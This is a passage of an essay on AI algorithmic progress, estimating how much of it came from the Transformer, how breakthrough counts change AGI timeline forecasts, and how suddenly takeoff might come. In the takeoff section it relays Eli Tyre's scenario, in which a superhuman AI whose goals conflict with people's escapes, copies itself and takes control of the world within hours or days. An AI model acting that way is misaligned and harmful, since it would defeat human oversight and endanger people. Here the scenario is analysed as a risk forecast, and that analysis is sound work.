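The two estimates nearly agree at small scale, where the measured gain of 7.9 is close to 7.2. They differ on how the gain changes as compute grows. Ho and colleagues lowered the loss of Transformers by the same percentage at every size, which gives a gain of 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵. On Gundlach's curves, the same thousandfold increase in compute would multiply the gain by about 15.

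If Gundlach is right that the Transformer's advantage grows as models get larger, Ho's method would count that growth as part of the yearly rate of progress, because models became larger each year. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* with an imaginary field that switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then only makes its models bigger. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025, Ho's method would record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms hadn't changed since 2018.

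A commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that the method would go wrong in this way. Ho's data includes models of different sizes from the same period, so the fit should in principle be able to separate the effect of time from that of compute. But the commenter added that the two are so strongly correlated in practice that the results are very noisy. Ho and colleagues tried formulas in which the scaling exponents could change over time, and these predicted the data about as well as their preferred one. When they left out the Transformers, they estimated a halving time of 8.8 months, with a range of −30.6 to 34.8 months, which is too wide to tell whether progress was fast, slow or negative.

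The evidence from published results therefore can't rule out Gundlach's explanation. Ho and colleagues had warned that their figure might be too low if the Transformer made it easier to use large amounts of compute well. In his February 2026 reply for Epoch AI, Anson Ho accepted that much of the measured progress could come from scaling up a few inventions. He also took seriously Parker Whitfill's criticism that developers with more compute may also have better methods. For that reason, Ho thought the true rate of progress might be up to nine times slower than his 2024 estimate.

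### The choice of reference method

If gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same algorithm but more compute each year. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but it doesn't grow at all compared with an ordinary Transformer, assuming that mixture-of-experts always halves the compute required.

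The difference between the two rates builds up quickly. At 63% a year, a laboratory that only changed the size of its models for eight years would appear to have made its algorithms 50 times as efficient. Both rates are correct, but only the second is evidence of whether the laboratory's researchers have found something new.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) uses figures from the first version of Gundlach's study to estimate the gain with compute held fixed instead. With training budgets growing as they did, efficiency relative to an LSTM improved by a factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. In training runs kept at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same inventions would have improved it by a factor of 155, doubling it about every 13 months. Even this slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer.

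The Transformer's own gain depends on the reference too. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012. If they had used xLSTM, the gain would have been slightly below 1, though xLSTM is an odd reference because it borrowed from the Transformer. The 2012 LSTM is also a poor guide to what researchers would have used without the Transformer, because they had better alternatives by 2017. The 352 measures the gain over an old method, not how much the field would have lost if nobody had invented the Transformer.

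### Small models and an old LSTM

The weakest step in the argument for 72% is the extrapolation. As Ho pointed out, Gundlach's team trained LSTMs with under 10¹⁷ FLOP and extended the curves to as much as 10²³ FLOP. A line that fits well within the tested range may still be wrong outside it. Gundlach's team changed the gap between the LSTM's and Transformer's scaling exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping both models' losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, and the total gain ranged from a factor of 485 to a factor of 35,860. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain in every case.

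The compute budgets are low compared with those of the largest models. Gundlach's trend line puts a 2025 model at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about a two-hundredth of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3. If the curves held up to that scale, the Transformer's gain would be even larger for the most advanced systems, but estimating it would require extrapolating further.

The experiments may underrate the one-layer LSTM. Its training traced errors back through only 32 tokens, so it had little opportunity to learn connections between distant words. On the other hand, every network read passages of just 128 tokens. Since LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens, longer passages might have favoured the Transformer even more. Researchers took years to find good settings for Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they found very little research on how best to enlarge LSTMs, and that better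 settings could change the curves.

Another limitation is that the LSTM had no attention. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 study of translation by Yamini Bansal and others, which compared Transformers with networks that mixed LSTM and Transformer parts. All improved at about the same rate as data increased. If that is also true of general text, much of the Transformer's growing advantage might come from attention, which recurrent networks had before 2017, and less from removing the recurrence.

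The step from LSTM to Transformer also adds residual connections, layer normalisation and feed-forward networks. The experiments don't divide the 352 among these parts, and their finding about the Model T suggests that any division would depend on which parts were changed first. Someone who traces the Transformer to many earlier inventions could accept the whole measurement and still credit much of the gain to those inventions.

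Forethought disputes the small share assigned to mixture-of-experts. Gundlach and colleagues took its efficiency gain from other studies and set it at 2x for every level of compute. Forethought cites two newer scaling studies that found larger gains, 7x at 10²² FLOP in one and 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. In both, the gain keeps growing with compute, whereas Aidan Clark and colleagues predicted in 2022 that it would shrink. Using 7x instead of 2x would raise the total gain from 3,360x to about 11,800x and lower the Transformer's share to 63%. Using 20x would lower that share to 56%.

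There may be other improvements of this kind that experiments on tiny models can't detect. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago, concludes that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and confirm.

### Byrnes's factor of ten

Byrnes used Gundlach's results in a broader accounting, mainly because of what that accounting might imply about takeoff. He considers the Transformer, with well-chosen settings, an important idea. He guesses that all other improvements to the core learning method since 2018 together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for the other changes Gundlach's team examined, and perhaps 2 for newer changes the team did not examine.

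He counts several kinds of progress separately. Some inventions let models handle much longer texts, mostly by reducing the memory that attention needs, and he couldn't find a good way to measure their value. Engineers also fit training programs to particular chips, which can save a lot of money, but the savings are limited because a chip can't run beyond its full capacity. Better data is another category.

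The last one consists of RLHF, reasoning and the ability to handle images. Byrnes says there is "no question that these are important", so his small number for progress in core algorithms after 2018 doesn't mean he thinks the Transformer was the only breakthrough.

As a check, Byrnes suggested that Karpathy's 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 might divide into a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for fitting the program to the chips and 8 for better data. These multiply to 600, but he chose them partly to show that his account could fit the total, so they are weak evidence for it. The small-scale Dwarkesh Podcast experiment is better evidence. Patel's team found that between 2019 and 2025 newer training recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.24 a year, and newer data by a factor of 1.51. The first figure is close to Byrnes's 30%,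 though the team thought that larger models would benefit more from the recipes.

### Amodei's factor of four a year

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a much higher figure in 2025, guessing that efficiency was now improving by a factor of about 4 a year. A paper his team published in 2020 had put the factor at 1.68. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Amodei calls an improvement that halves the cost of a given result a "2x compute multiplier". He wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds medium ones of about 2, and occasionally finds very large ones of about 10.

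Byrnes found this hard to believe. Amodei had been working on Transformer language models for at least seven years, and a fourfold gain each year would compound to about 16,000-fold. Byrnes suspected that some of the multipliers were really growth in computing power counted twice. Suppose a company's chips do 60% of the work they are capable of. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. If engineers bring it back to 60%, they make training 1.5 times as efficient, but they only restore the output expected from the added chips. Multiplying that 1.5 by the growth in chips would count part of that growth twice.

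A commenter's figures support part of this. Large training runs used about 30% of their chips' capacity in 2019 and between 38% and 55% from 2022 to 2024, an improvement of less than a factor of two despite a great deal of engineering.

Other commenters objected that Amodei had given 4 as the rate "today", not for all seven years. Byrnes conceded the point about wording but still thought Amodei must mean a total of at least 3,000. The total could be much lower. If the rate was 1.68 until 2020 and then rose steadily to 4 by 2025, the seven-year total would be about 330. This is still far above 10, but Amodei may have included better data and software for particular chips, which Byrnes counts separately. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, while Amodei can see his company's unpublished results. The public evidence supports Byrnes's lower figure for core algorithms better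 than it supports his account of what Amodei meant.

One commenter objected that Gundlach's team had tested only a handful of inventions, when the field had produced more than 40. The commenter listed many from DeepSeek's and Moonshot's recent models, and thought that Muon, the update rule from the nanoGPT speedrun, doubled efficiency by itself. A member of the team replied that they had set out to explain Ho's estimate, which ends in 2023, and that most of these inventions came later. After reading the comments, Byrnes raised his own figure, which had been between 3 and 5, to 10.

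The same commenter pointed out that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two families of models from 2023 on a test of common sense with roughly a tenth of their compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher might have had better data, since DeepMind trained it on far more books.

### Progress in benchmark scores

All these shares are based on how well a model predicts text. A reader of Byrnes's post argued that RLHF and reasoning could also be measured as gains in efficiency, because a small model with that training can match a much larger one without it. This requires measuring progress by benchmark scores instead of loss, which gives much higher estimates.

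*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale, and Anson Ho gives its main estimate as an efficiency gain of about 6× a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the models that had reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, and found gains of 16× to 60× a year between 2023 and 2025. In 2026, Ho guessed that the gain across all stages of training was about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

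These figures include methods that Gundlach's total leaves out, and some of those methods save less compute than they seem to. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model's recorded compute usually excludes the compute used to train the large one. Developers also choose training data that resembles the benchmarks. None of the figures shows whether the gains depend on scale. The data behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* doesn't include enough starting models across a wide enough range of compute to test this.

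Ho noted that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. He found it hard to attribute that to better algorithms, because the two designs look so similar, and thought data explained much of it. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so all of that gain would come on top of the switch from LSTMs. If the switch improved efficiency by a factor of 352 and later improvements by a factor of a million, the Transformer's share of the total gain would be about 30% on a logarithmic scale.

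## How the count changes forecasts of when advanced AI arrives

A forecaster who thinks that advanced AI needs a few more breakthroughs can estimate the wait from history:

average wait = breakthroughs still needed / breakthroughs per year

Yudkowsky's estimate of "zero to two" gives the first number but not the second. Both numbers depend on how large a step has to be to count as a breakthrough, and the first also depends on what the AI must be able to do. AI that can do a laboratory's research without help may need fewer breakthroughs than AI that can do nearly every job.

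### Three forecasts based on a count

John Wentworth made a forecast of this kind in 2022, when he thought deep learning was about one Transformer-sized shift away from human-level AI. The models of 2020 to 2022 were far better than anything from before the Transformer, and he expected another improvement as large to bring AI at least to human level. To estimate the rate, he counted two past shifts, the rise of deep learning and the Transformer, but not diffusion models. The two shifts came about five years apart, and the Transformer was already five years old, so by naive extrapolation the next shift was due.

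Wentworth thought the five-year gap had been unusually short and that the next shift would be harder to find. Transformers had also taken two or three years to produce impressive models, and he expected a similar delay after the next shift. He put the chance of human-level AI within about five years at 20–30%, and said he would expect a much longer wait if another year or two passed without a shift.

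Ryan Greenblatt used a stricter unit in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025 by Redwood Research, an AI safety group. He counted only advances that push progress above its existing trend, not those that keep it on trend. Anthropic had officially predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance because it would require much faster progress than the trends indicated. A massive breakthrough could speed progress up that much, but he thought such breakthroughs came more like once every ten years than once every couple of years, at least for automating software engineering.

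*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a post from early 2025, counts in smaller units. It argues that the two years between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3 brought one major breakthrough, the arrival of reasoning models, and that AI able to replace people in over 95% of economic activity needs at least several more. Even its fast scenario therefore takes at least twice as long as those two years, so such AI would not arrive before the end of 2028 unless researchers are lucky.

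| Forecast | What counts as a breakthrough | Still needed | Past rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth, 2022 | a shift as large as the Transformer | about 1 | one in about 5 years |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | an advance that breaks the trend | probably 1, to meet Anthropic's date | about one in 10 years |
| *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* | an advance as large as reasoning models | several | one every 2 years or more |

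### One large breakthrough or five smaller ones

Suppose one forecaster thinks advanced AI needs one large breakthrough, and that these arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year. Another thinks it needs five smaller ones, which arrive at a rate of 0.5 a year. Both expect an average wait of ten years, so they may seem to agree.

They don't agree about the near future. If breakthroughs arrive independently and at a steady average rate λ (a Poisson process), the chance that at least k of them arrive within t years is

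P = 1 − Σ e^(−λt) (λt)^i / i!

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k − 1. For the first forecaster, the chance of arrival within two years is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. The second forecaster expects one breakthrough in that time and needs five, which has a chance of only 0.4%.

| Time from now | One needed, 0.1 a year | Five needed, 0.5 a year | One needed, 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 18% | 0.4% | 63% |
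| 5 years | 39% | 11% | 92% |
| 10 years | 63% | 56% | 99% |
| 20 years | 86% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Average wait | 10 years | 10 years | 2 years |

A single event can happen at any time, while the delays before five events partly average out. So someone who counts one large breakthrough should think it more likely both that advanced AI arrives within two years and that it doesn't arrive for twenty. A government deciding whether to prepare now would care much more about the difference between an 18% and a 0.4% chance of arrival within two years than about the shared average.

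The last column mixes units by combining the first forecaster's number of advances needed with the second forecaster's rate. This reduces the average wait to two years, but neither forecaster expects it to be that short.

This mistake is easy to make with real forecasts. Someone could take Wentworth's idea that one shift is missing, then estimate the rate from Jack Morris's list of four breakthroughs between 2012 and 2024, about one every four years. But Morris's list includes RLHF and reasoning, and Wentworth might not count either as a shift as large as the Transformer.

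### Rates estimated from one or two events

Even with consistent units, the rate of large breakthroughs is very uncertain because there have been so few. If a decade contained exactly one, the usual 95% range for the underlying rate is from about one every two years to one every few centuries. Counting smaller breakthroughs gives a larger sample, but the forecaster then has to judge how many more of them advanced AI needs, which can't be determined from the historical record.

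In a Poisson process, the next shift does not become more likely as time passes without one. If shifts arrive every five years on average, the expected wait after five quiet years is still five years. A quiet period can only be a reason to lower the estimate of the rate. This supports Wentworth's plan to expect a longer wait if nothing happened, but not the naive extrapolation that made the next shift seem imminent.

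By the same arithmetic, Wentworth's and Greenblatt's estimates are closer than they look. If a shift takes two and a half years to produce impressive models, human-level AI within five years requires a shift in the first two and a half. At one shift every five years, the chance of that is 39%. Wentworth's 20–30% corresponds to roughly one shift every seven to eleven years, so after his adjustments his rate was close to Greenblatt's. Even if there has been no shift in the four years since 2022, that is only weak evidence for the slower rate, because a four-year gap would occur 45% of the time at one shift every five years and 67% of the time at one a decade.

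The shift Wentworth thought was missing may have happened, though. He defined it by the size of the improvement, and the best models of 2026 are so far ahead of those of 2022 that the improvement may already be as large as he had in mind. But the 2026 models still can't do many ordinary jobs on their own. Either the improvement is smaller than it looks, or he was wrong to expect that one more of that size would be enough.

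### Extrapolating a trend

Most forecasters now avoid counting breakthroughs. They pick a measure of what AI can do, fit a line to its past growth and ask when the line reaches the level they care about. The most popular measure is METR's time horizon. METR records how long a skilled person needs for various software tasks and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. If the horizon doubles every D days, then

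days to reach the target = D × log₂(target / current horizon)

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 170 days. He estimated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. Four years contain 8.6 doublings, a factor of nearly 390, so his starting point must have been tasks of about 26 minutes. With the longer-run average doubling time of 210 days, his estimate would have been about five years.

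He guessed that once AI could do month-long tasks, it would take perhaps two more years to automate research engineering fully, then between three months and a year and a half to automate the rest of AI research. That would put full automation between late 2031 and early 2033. He gave it a 45% chance of happening by the start of 2033, and wrote that most of the ways it could happen before 2028 involved a large trend-breaking breakthrough.

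A trend of this kind already includes the effect of past advances, such as the rise in the time horizon that came from reasoning models. A forecaster who extends the line and then adds extra progress for the next advance of that size counts that advance twice. Greenblatt made this point when he wrote that some substantial advances were already "priced in". Extending the line also assumes that new advances will keep coming. On Epoch AI's index, a gain of 60 points would take four years at the recent pace of 15 points a year, but seven and a half at the earlier pace of 8 if the methods behind the acceleration stopped producing gains and nothing replaced them.

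The more serious weakness appears when AI needs an ability the measure doesn't test. METR's tasks are fairly self-contained, and a program can check many of the results. If real jobs require learning from months of experience, and current training methods can't produce that ability, the line could pass one month, or one year, without AI being able to do those jobs. A rule of thumb from METR, which 80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin relays in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, makes this a little more plausible. Of the tasks a model completes half the time overall, it always succeeds at about a third, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. Repeated attempts help with the middle group but not with the last one.

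Trend extrapolation still depends on how many breakthroughs are missing, because it assumes there are none beyond those that will arrive at the usual pace.

### Whether AI is changing the rate

All the calculations so far use a constant rate, but AI now does a growing share of AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that the company's agents do three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers.

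Three times as much work needn't produce three times as many breakthroughs. OpenAI warned that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with these measures. People still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. In the company's figures from November, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*).

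Anthropic published similar figures earlier in the year. Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged, each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months before, and Claude's success rate on hard open-ended programming tasks had risen from 10% to about 75% in nine months. The evidence on choosing research directions is more relevant to breakthroughs. In cases where Anthropic's researchers had gone in the wrong direction, its Mythos model suggested a better one 64% of the time. Wiblin points out that it is easier to beat people on decisions they admit were mistakes. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, the model had a better idea only 20% of the time, and an AI judged which idea was better. Still, improving on a fifth of leading researchers' good decisions would not be a small contribution.

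Greenblatt estimated that making engineers effectively ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, since research also needs ideas and computing power for experiments. If the breakthrough rate rose in proportion, from 0.1 to 0.17 a year, the chance of a breakthrough within two years would rise from 18% to 29%. The effect would be much larger over time if the rate kept rising, as in a hypothetical case where it doubled every two years.

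| Time from now | One needed, starting at 0.1 a year | Five needed, starting at 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25% | 1.6% |
| 5 years | 74% | 80% |

Counting one large breakthrough rather than five smaller ones changes a two-year forecast a great deal, but a five-year forecast hardly at all. The five-year forecast depends mostly on how fast research speeds up, which nobody has measured well. The Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions*, which otherwise relies on METR's trend, calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest "blank spots" in its forecast.

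The effect may be smaller, because problems in a field tend to get harder as researchers solve the easy ones. One AI researcher told Wiblin that, with shared code and better tools, some doctoral work that took a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon. Yet progress stayed roughly constant over that decade. Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens to thousands without a comparable increase in speed. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects AI tools to bring a year or more of rapid progress, but doesn't expect models to keep accelerating their own development.

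Greenblatt gave another reason why trend-breaking advances might become rarer. In a large field, hundreds of improvements arrive every year and their effects average out, so an improvement has to be bigger to stand out from the trend. He added that this argument weakens if the value of research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few results matter more than all the others combined. A larger field would then mainly have more chances to find one of those few results.

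The best public test so far is Anthropic's own capability index. With Mythos, the index rose by about six months' worth of progress in three months. Over the next two months it returned to its earlier pace, even though Anthropic's researchers were by then using Mythos in their work. Two readings two months apart are weak evidence, but they fit a one-time gain from a larger model better than a permanent increase in the rate of discovery.

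### The forecasts as they stand in December 2026

Most forecasts from the past two years predicted slower AI progress than occurred. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares many of them with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd found that what they promised within six months generally took six to 18 months.

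| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 survey: AI solves a famous unsolved maths problem around 2054 (median) | AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025: 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: an 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
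| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress | events moved 70–90% as fast |

Todd says two mistakes made his forecasts of AI progress too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentage scores. Going from 2% to 4% on a hard test can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so progress can be fast even while scores are low.

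Greenblatt also extrapolated too slowly. From his starting point of about 26 minutes in August 2025, the figure grew to three hours by the following April, doubling roughly every three months instead of every five and a half. He had given only about a 25% chance that such a pace would last until 2028. He also expected AI companies' revenue to reach about $100 billion a year around May 2027, and two companies reached that ten months early. He may have been too optimistic about work inside the laboratories. He expected AI to typically complete engineering tasks lasting nearly a day by the end of 2026, while OpenAI's agents were completing just under half of research tasks lasting two to four hours. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of task differ and METR has run out of tasks hard enough to test the best models properly.

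Anthropic's prediction is the main one that looks too fast. Greenblatt proposed calling it false if AI obviously couldn't do the work by July 2027, which is still seven months away. But powerful AI, as he defines it, could run AI research with practically no human help, and OpenAI's figures are far short of that.

In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis had made nearly the opposite forecast. *A Bear Case* ruled out AGI from known methods. It also predicted that agents based on language models would stay unreliable outside a fixed set of tasks, and that reports of AI making discoveries by itself would turn out to be misleading. Ruthenis expected someone to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and put the remaining time at five to 15 years.

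His predictions about discovery and about programming agents have mostly failed. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, and software agents often finished work that would take a person a day. But he was too optimistic about FrontierMath, which he mostly expected AI to beat by the end of 2025, when the best score was 40%. He also wrote that if mathematics were "solved", he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might be invalid. He didn't define "solved", but it would be hard to argue that this exception is irrelevant now.

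Ruthenis's claim that reinforcement learning wouldn't carry over well to work that nobody can check quickly has held up better. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm where an AI manages the staff and the orders. It found the café an electricity supplier, but it also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and in two months the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. In a simulated vending-machine business, leading models made about $10,000, while the test's designers thought a good human player could make over $60,000. These models had still improved a great deal in a year. Nobody knows whether they are improving as fast at messy work as at programming, because there is no common scale for the two.

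His main claim, that AGI needs a different approach, is still open. Success at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, doesn't refute it. His dates have hardly been tested either, since the earliest is 2030.

The post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* said that very fast progress would require at least one breakthrough a year as large as reasoning models, probably including one that lets models keep learning as they work. Several of its signs of fast progress have appeared, including near-perfect scores on FrontierMath and useful agents, which its fast scenario placed in 2026. But as far as outsiders can tell, the yearly breakthroughs have not happened. Either the abilities needed fewer breakthroughs than the post assumed, or laboratories made some in private.

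### Views on whether AI needs a new paradigm

In October 2025 many people in the industry thought useful agents would require a major change. Some said models needed continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. Others said they needed a better internal model of the world, or a hundredfold gain in reliability. Karpathy thought it would take about ten years to make agents work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin considered Claude Opus 4.5 the key advance, but knew of no progress on the supposed obstacles. The best explanation he had heard was that more data, compute and reinforcement learning had made each step reliable enough for a long series of steps to succeed.

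People who count missing breakthroughs may be counting obstacles that aren't real. But the people who named those obstacles were often thinking of whole jobs rather than programming tasks, and AI still can't do most whole jobs.

Outsiders also can't rule out that the leading models involved something new, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish their architectures in full. Mythos is rumoured to have about five times as many parameters as Anthropic's previous large models, and Wiblin thinks its size alone might explain the jump in performance. OpenAI reportedly kept the same base model from o1 to GPT-5, and the designs that other companies publish are still mostly Transformers or hybrids. None of this suggests a new paradigm since reasoning models, but a company that had found one would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret.

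Informed people still give very different answers. Bob McGrew thinks researchers have already made the necessary breakthroughs, while Ilya Sutskever expects the field will have to return to basic research. Paul Christiano, who argued for smooth progress in 2021, wrote in March 2026 that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends". He added that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI coming soon. Wiblin finds full automation of AI research by 2028 plausible if present trends continue, but thinks it could also take until the mid-2030s. He says current methods may be unable to produce original insight or the ability to learn quickly in situations unlike the training data. He was speaking in July, before most of the year's results in mathematics, so original insight now looks like less of a barrier, at least in that field.

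Limits on money and chips could also slow progress before anyone finds out who is right. By 2030 AI companies will be using such a large share of the world's chips that they can no longer grow by taking chips from phones and games consoles. If progress still depends mainly on scale then, it should fall below the trend, and a forecaster who had assumed that no breakthroughs were missing would discover that one was needed to keep the trend going.

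*A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in 2026 as expecting AGI in "maybe 2030, plus or minus a year", and saying that it may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". One breakthrough in about four years implies a rate of 0.25 a year, and two imply 0.5. These rates are high for big breakthroughs compared with Greenblatt's, although Hassabis may be using a smaller unit. His narrow range of dates is harder to explain. If breakthroughs arrived at random at those rates, the last one needed would have only a 19% chance of arriving three to five years from now if AGI needs one, and a 27% chance if it needs two. To be confident of 2030 give or take a year, Hassabis would need other evidence, such as trends in performance or promising work inside his own laboratory.

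## How the count changes forecasts of how suddenly it arrives

Two forecasters who both expect AGI in 2030 can disagree about what 2029 will look like. One may expect AI that already does most office work, while the other may expect tools only a little better than today's. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and forecasters call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. In Paul Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate.

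For this question, it matters less how many breakthroughs are missing than whether any are.

### Tyre's two cases

Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, responded to Yudkowsky's "zero to two more breakthroughs" by arguing that there is an enormous difference between zero and one. If the number is zero, present methods are enough. Developers would train models on web text, then use reinforcement learning with checkable rewards and artificial data from stronger models. Each generation would do the work of a more senior employee, from intern to developer to head of research. The last steps might take only months or weeks inside one company, but a slightly weaker model would always come first.

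In the other case, models become superhuman in various fields but can't do open-ended science because they lack something, which in Tyre's example is the ability to reorganise their concepts through experience. Someone then finds the missing piece and adds it to a training process that already produces encyclopaedic knowledge, a vast working memory and very fast thinking. The first system with this piece might be as crude for its kind as GPT-2 was among language models and still be the most capable being on Earth. If its goals conflicted with people's, Tyre would expect it to escape, copy itself and take control of the world. The whole change could take hours or days.

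*beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) helps explain why a missing ability to learn could matter so much. Models generate text at about 100 times human speed, but under RLVR they gain deep skills only as fast as developers release new versions, which takes weeks to months. A system that learned from its own work as fast as it generates text would gain a year's experience in under four days.

If no insight is missing, progress depends on huge data centres and a great deal of money, so governments can identify the companies involved and set conditions before the next step. If an insight is missing, the decisive event is one researcher's idea, which Tyre thinks might be extremely difficult to prevent. He may overstate the difficulty a little, because his new system owes much of its advantage to existing models, so whoever has the idea also needs access to a good model.

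Tyre's second case also requires the missing breakthrough to provide an ability that the old methods would not produce at any practical scale, not just a large saving in compute. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year (a made-up rate). An advance that multiplies it by 7, Ho and colleagues' estimate for the Transformer, then provides about ten months of progress at once. One that multiplies it by 352, Gundlach's figure, provides two and a half years. Both are big jumps, but neither would turn useful tools into superintelligence. Someone who measures breakthroughs by the compute they save can therefore expect several more the size of the Transformer and still expect a fairly gradual takeoff.

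### Methods that start out weak

One commenter asked Tyre why the missing insight wouldn't arrive gradually too. The commenter argued that researchers usually invent a poor version of a method first, one that improves only a little on what exists, and then a better one. The example was reasoning models, arguably the largest publicly known breakthrough of the previous year and a half. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023, ten months before it released o1. Developers also try new methods at small scale first, although progress can be jumpier because they do large training runs only occasionally.

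The commenter gave about a 10% chance that a big breakthrough, made over about a month, would lead to very powerful AI from a starting point well below it. They also gave about a 40% chance, though they were quite unsure of this number, that very powerful AI would emerge while progress was unusually fast because of some shift invented within the past year. If the two possibilities don't overlap, even this critic of sudden breakthroughs saw about a 50% chance that a recent one would play a large part.

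Progress on reasoning models looked gradual from inside OpenAI, but more sudden to the public, who knew little about them before September 2024. A government that relies on public releases could face an abrupt change even if the laboratory's own graphs showed smooth progress.

Tyre had partly anticipated the reply. He accepted that the first version might not be very good, but thought its developers would be tempted to scale it up if it did something no earlier model could do. So the disagreement is about how long the weak versions last.

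### Byrnes on how quickly a new paradigm matures

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that LLMs will never become superintelligent. He expects someone to find a different, more brain-like learning algorithm, probably in 5 to 25 years, and thinks weak versions of it would hardly be noticed. Once the algorithm does anything that makes it look like a path to AGI, he expects superintelligence to take between zero and 30 more person-years of research, over two years at most. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same progress.

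One of Byrnes's reasons is the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm. Its design fits in a small genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people went on to invent farming and rockets. He concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful algorithm must exist, though nobody has worked out what it is.

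His other main reason is that LLMs became useful early by imitating human writing. An algorithm without that shortcut has to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and would be less useful than an LLM for most of its development. Most of the hard research would therefore happen while few people were paying attention, and the new method would be nearly finished by the time it could do things that LLMs can't.

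Byrnes also expects training to need only about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or 2 × 10²² FLOP. Such a run would cost about $13,000 at one commenter's price of $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Tens of thousands of groups could afford it, so knowing where the large data centres are would help governments only slightly. He thinks the only realistic way to slow down is for one group to keep the algorithm secret and spend its lead on testing, which might gain some months. He is pessimistic about public campaigns against LLMs too, because researchers who want to replace LLMs can present themselves as the campaigners' allies.

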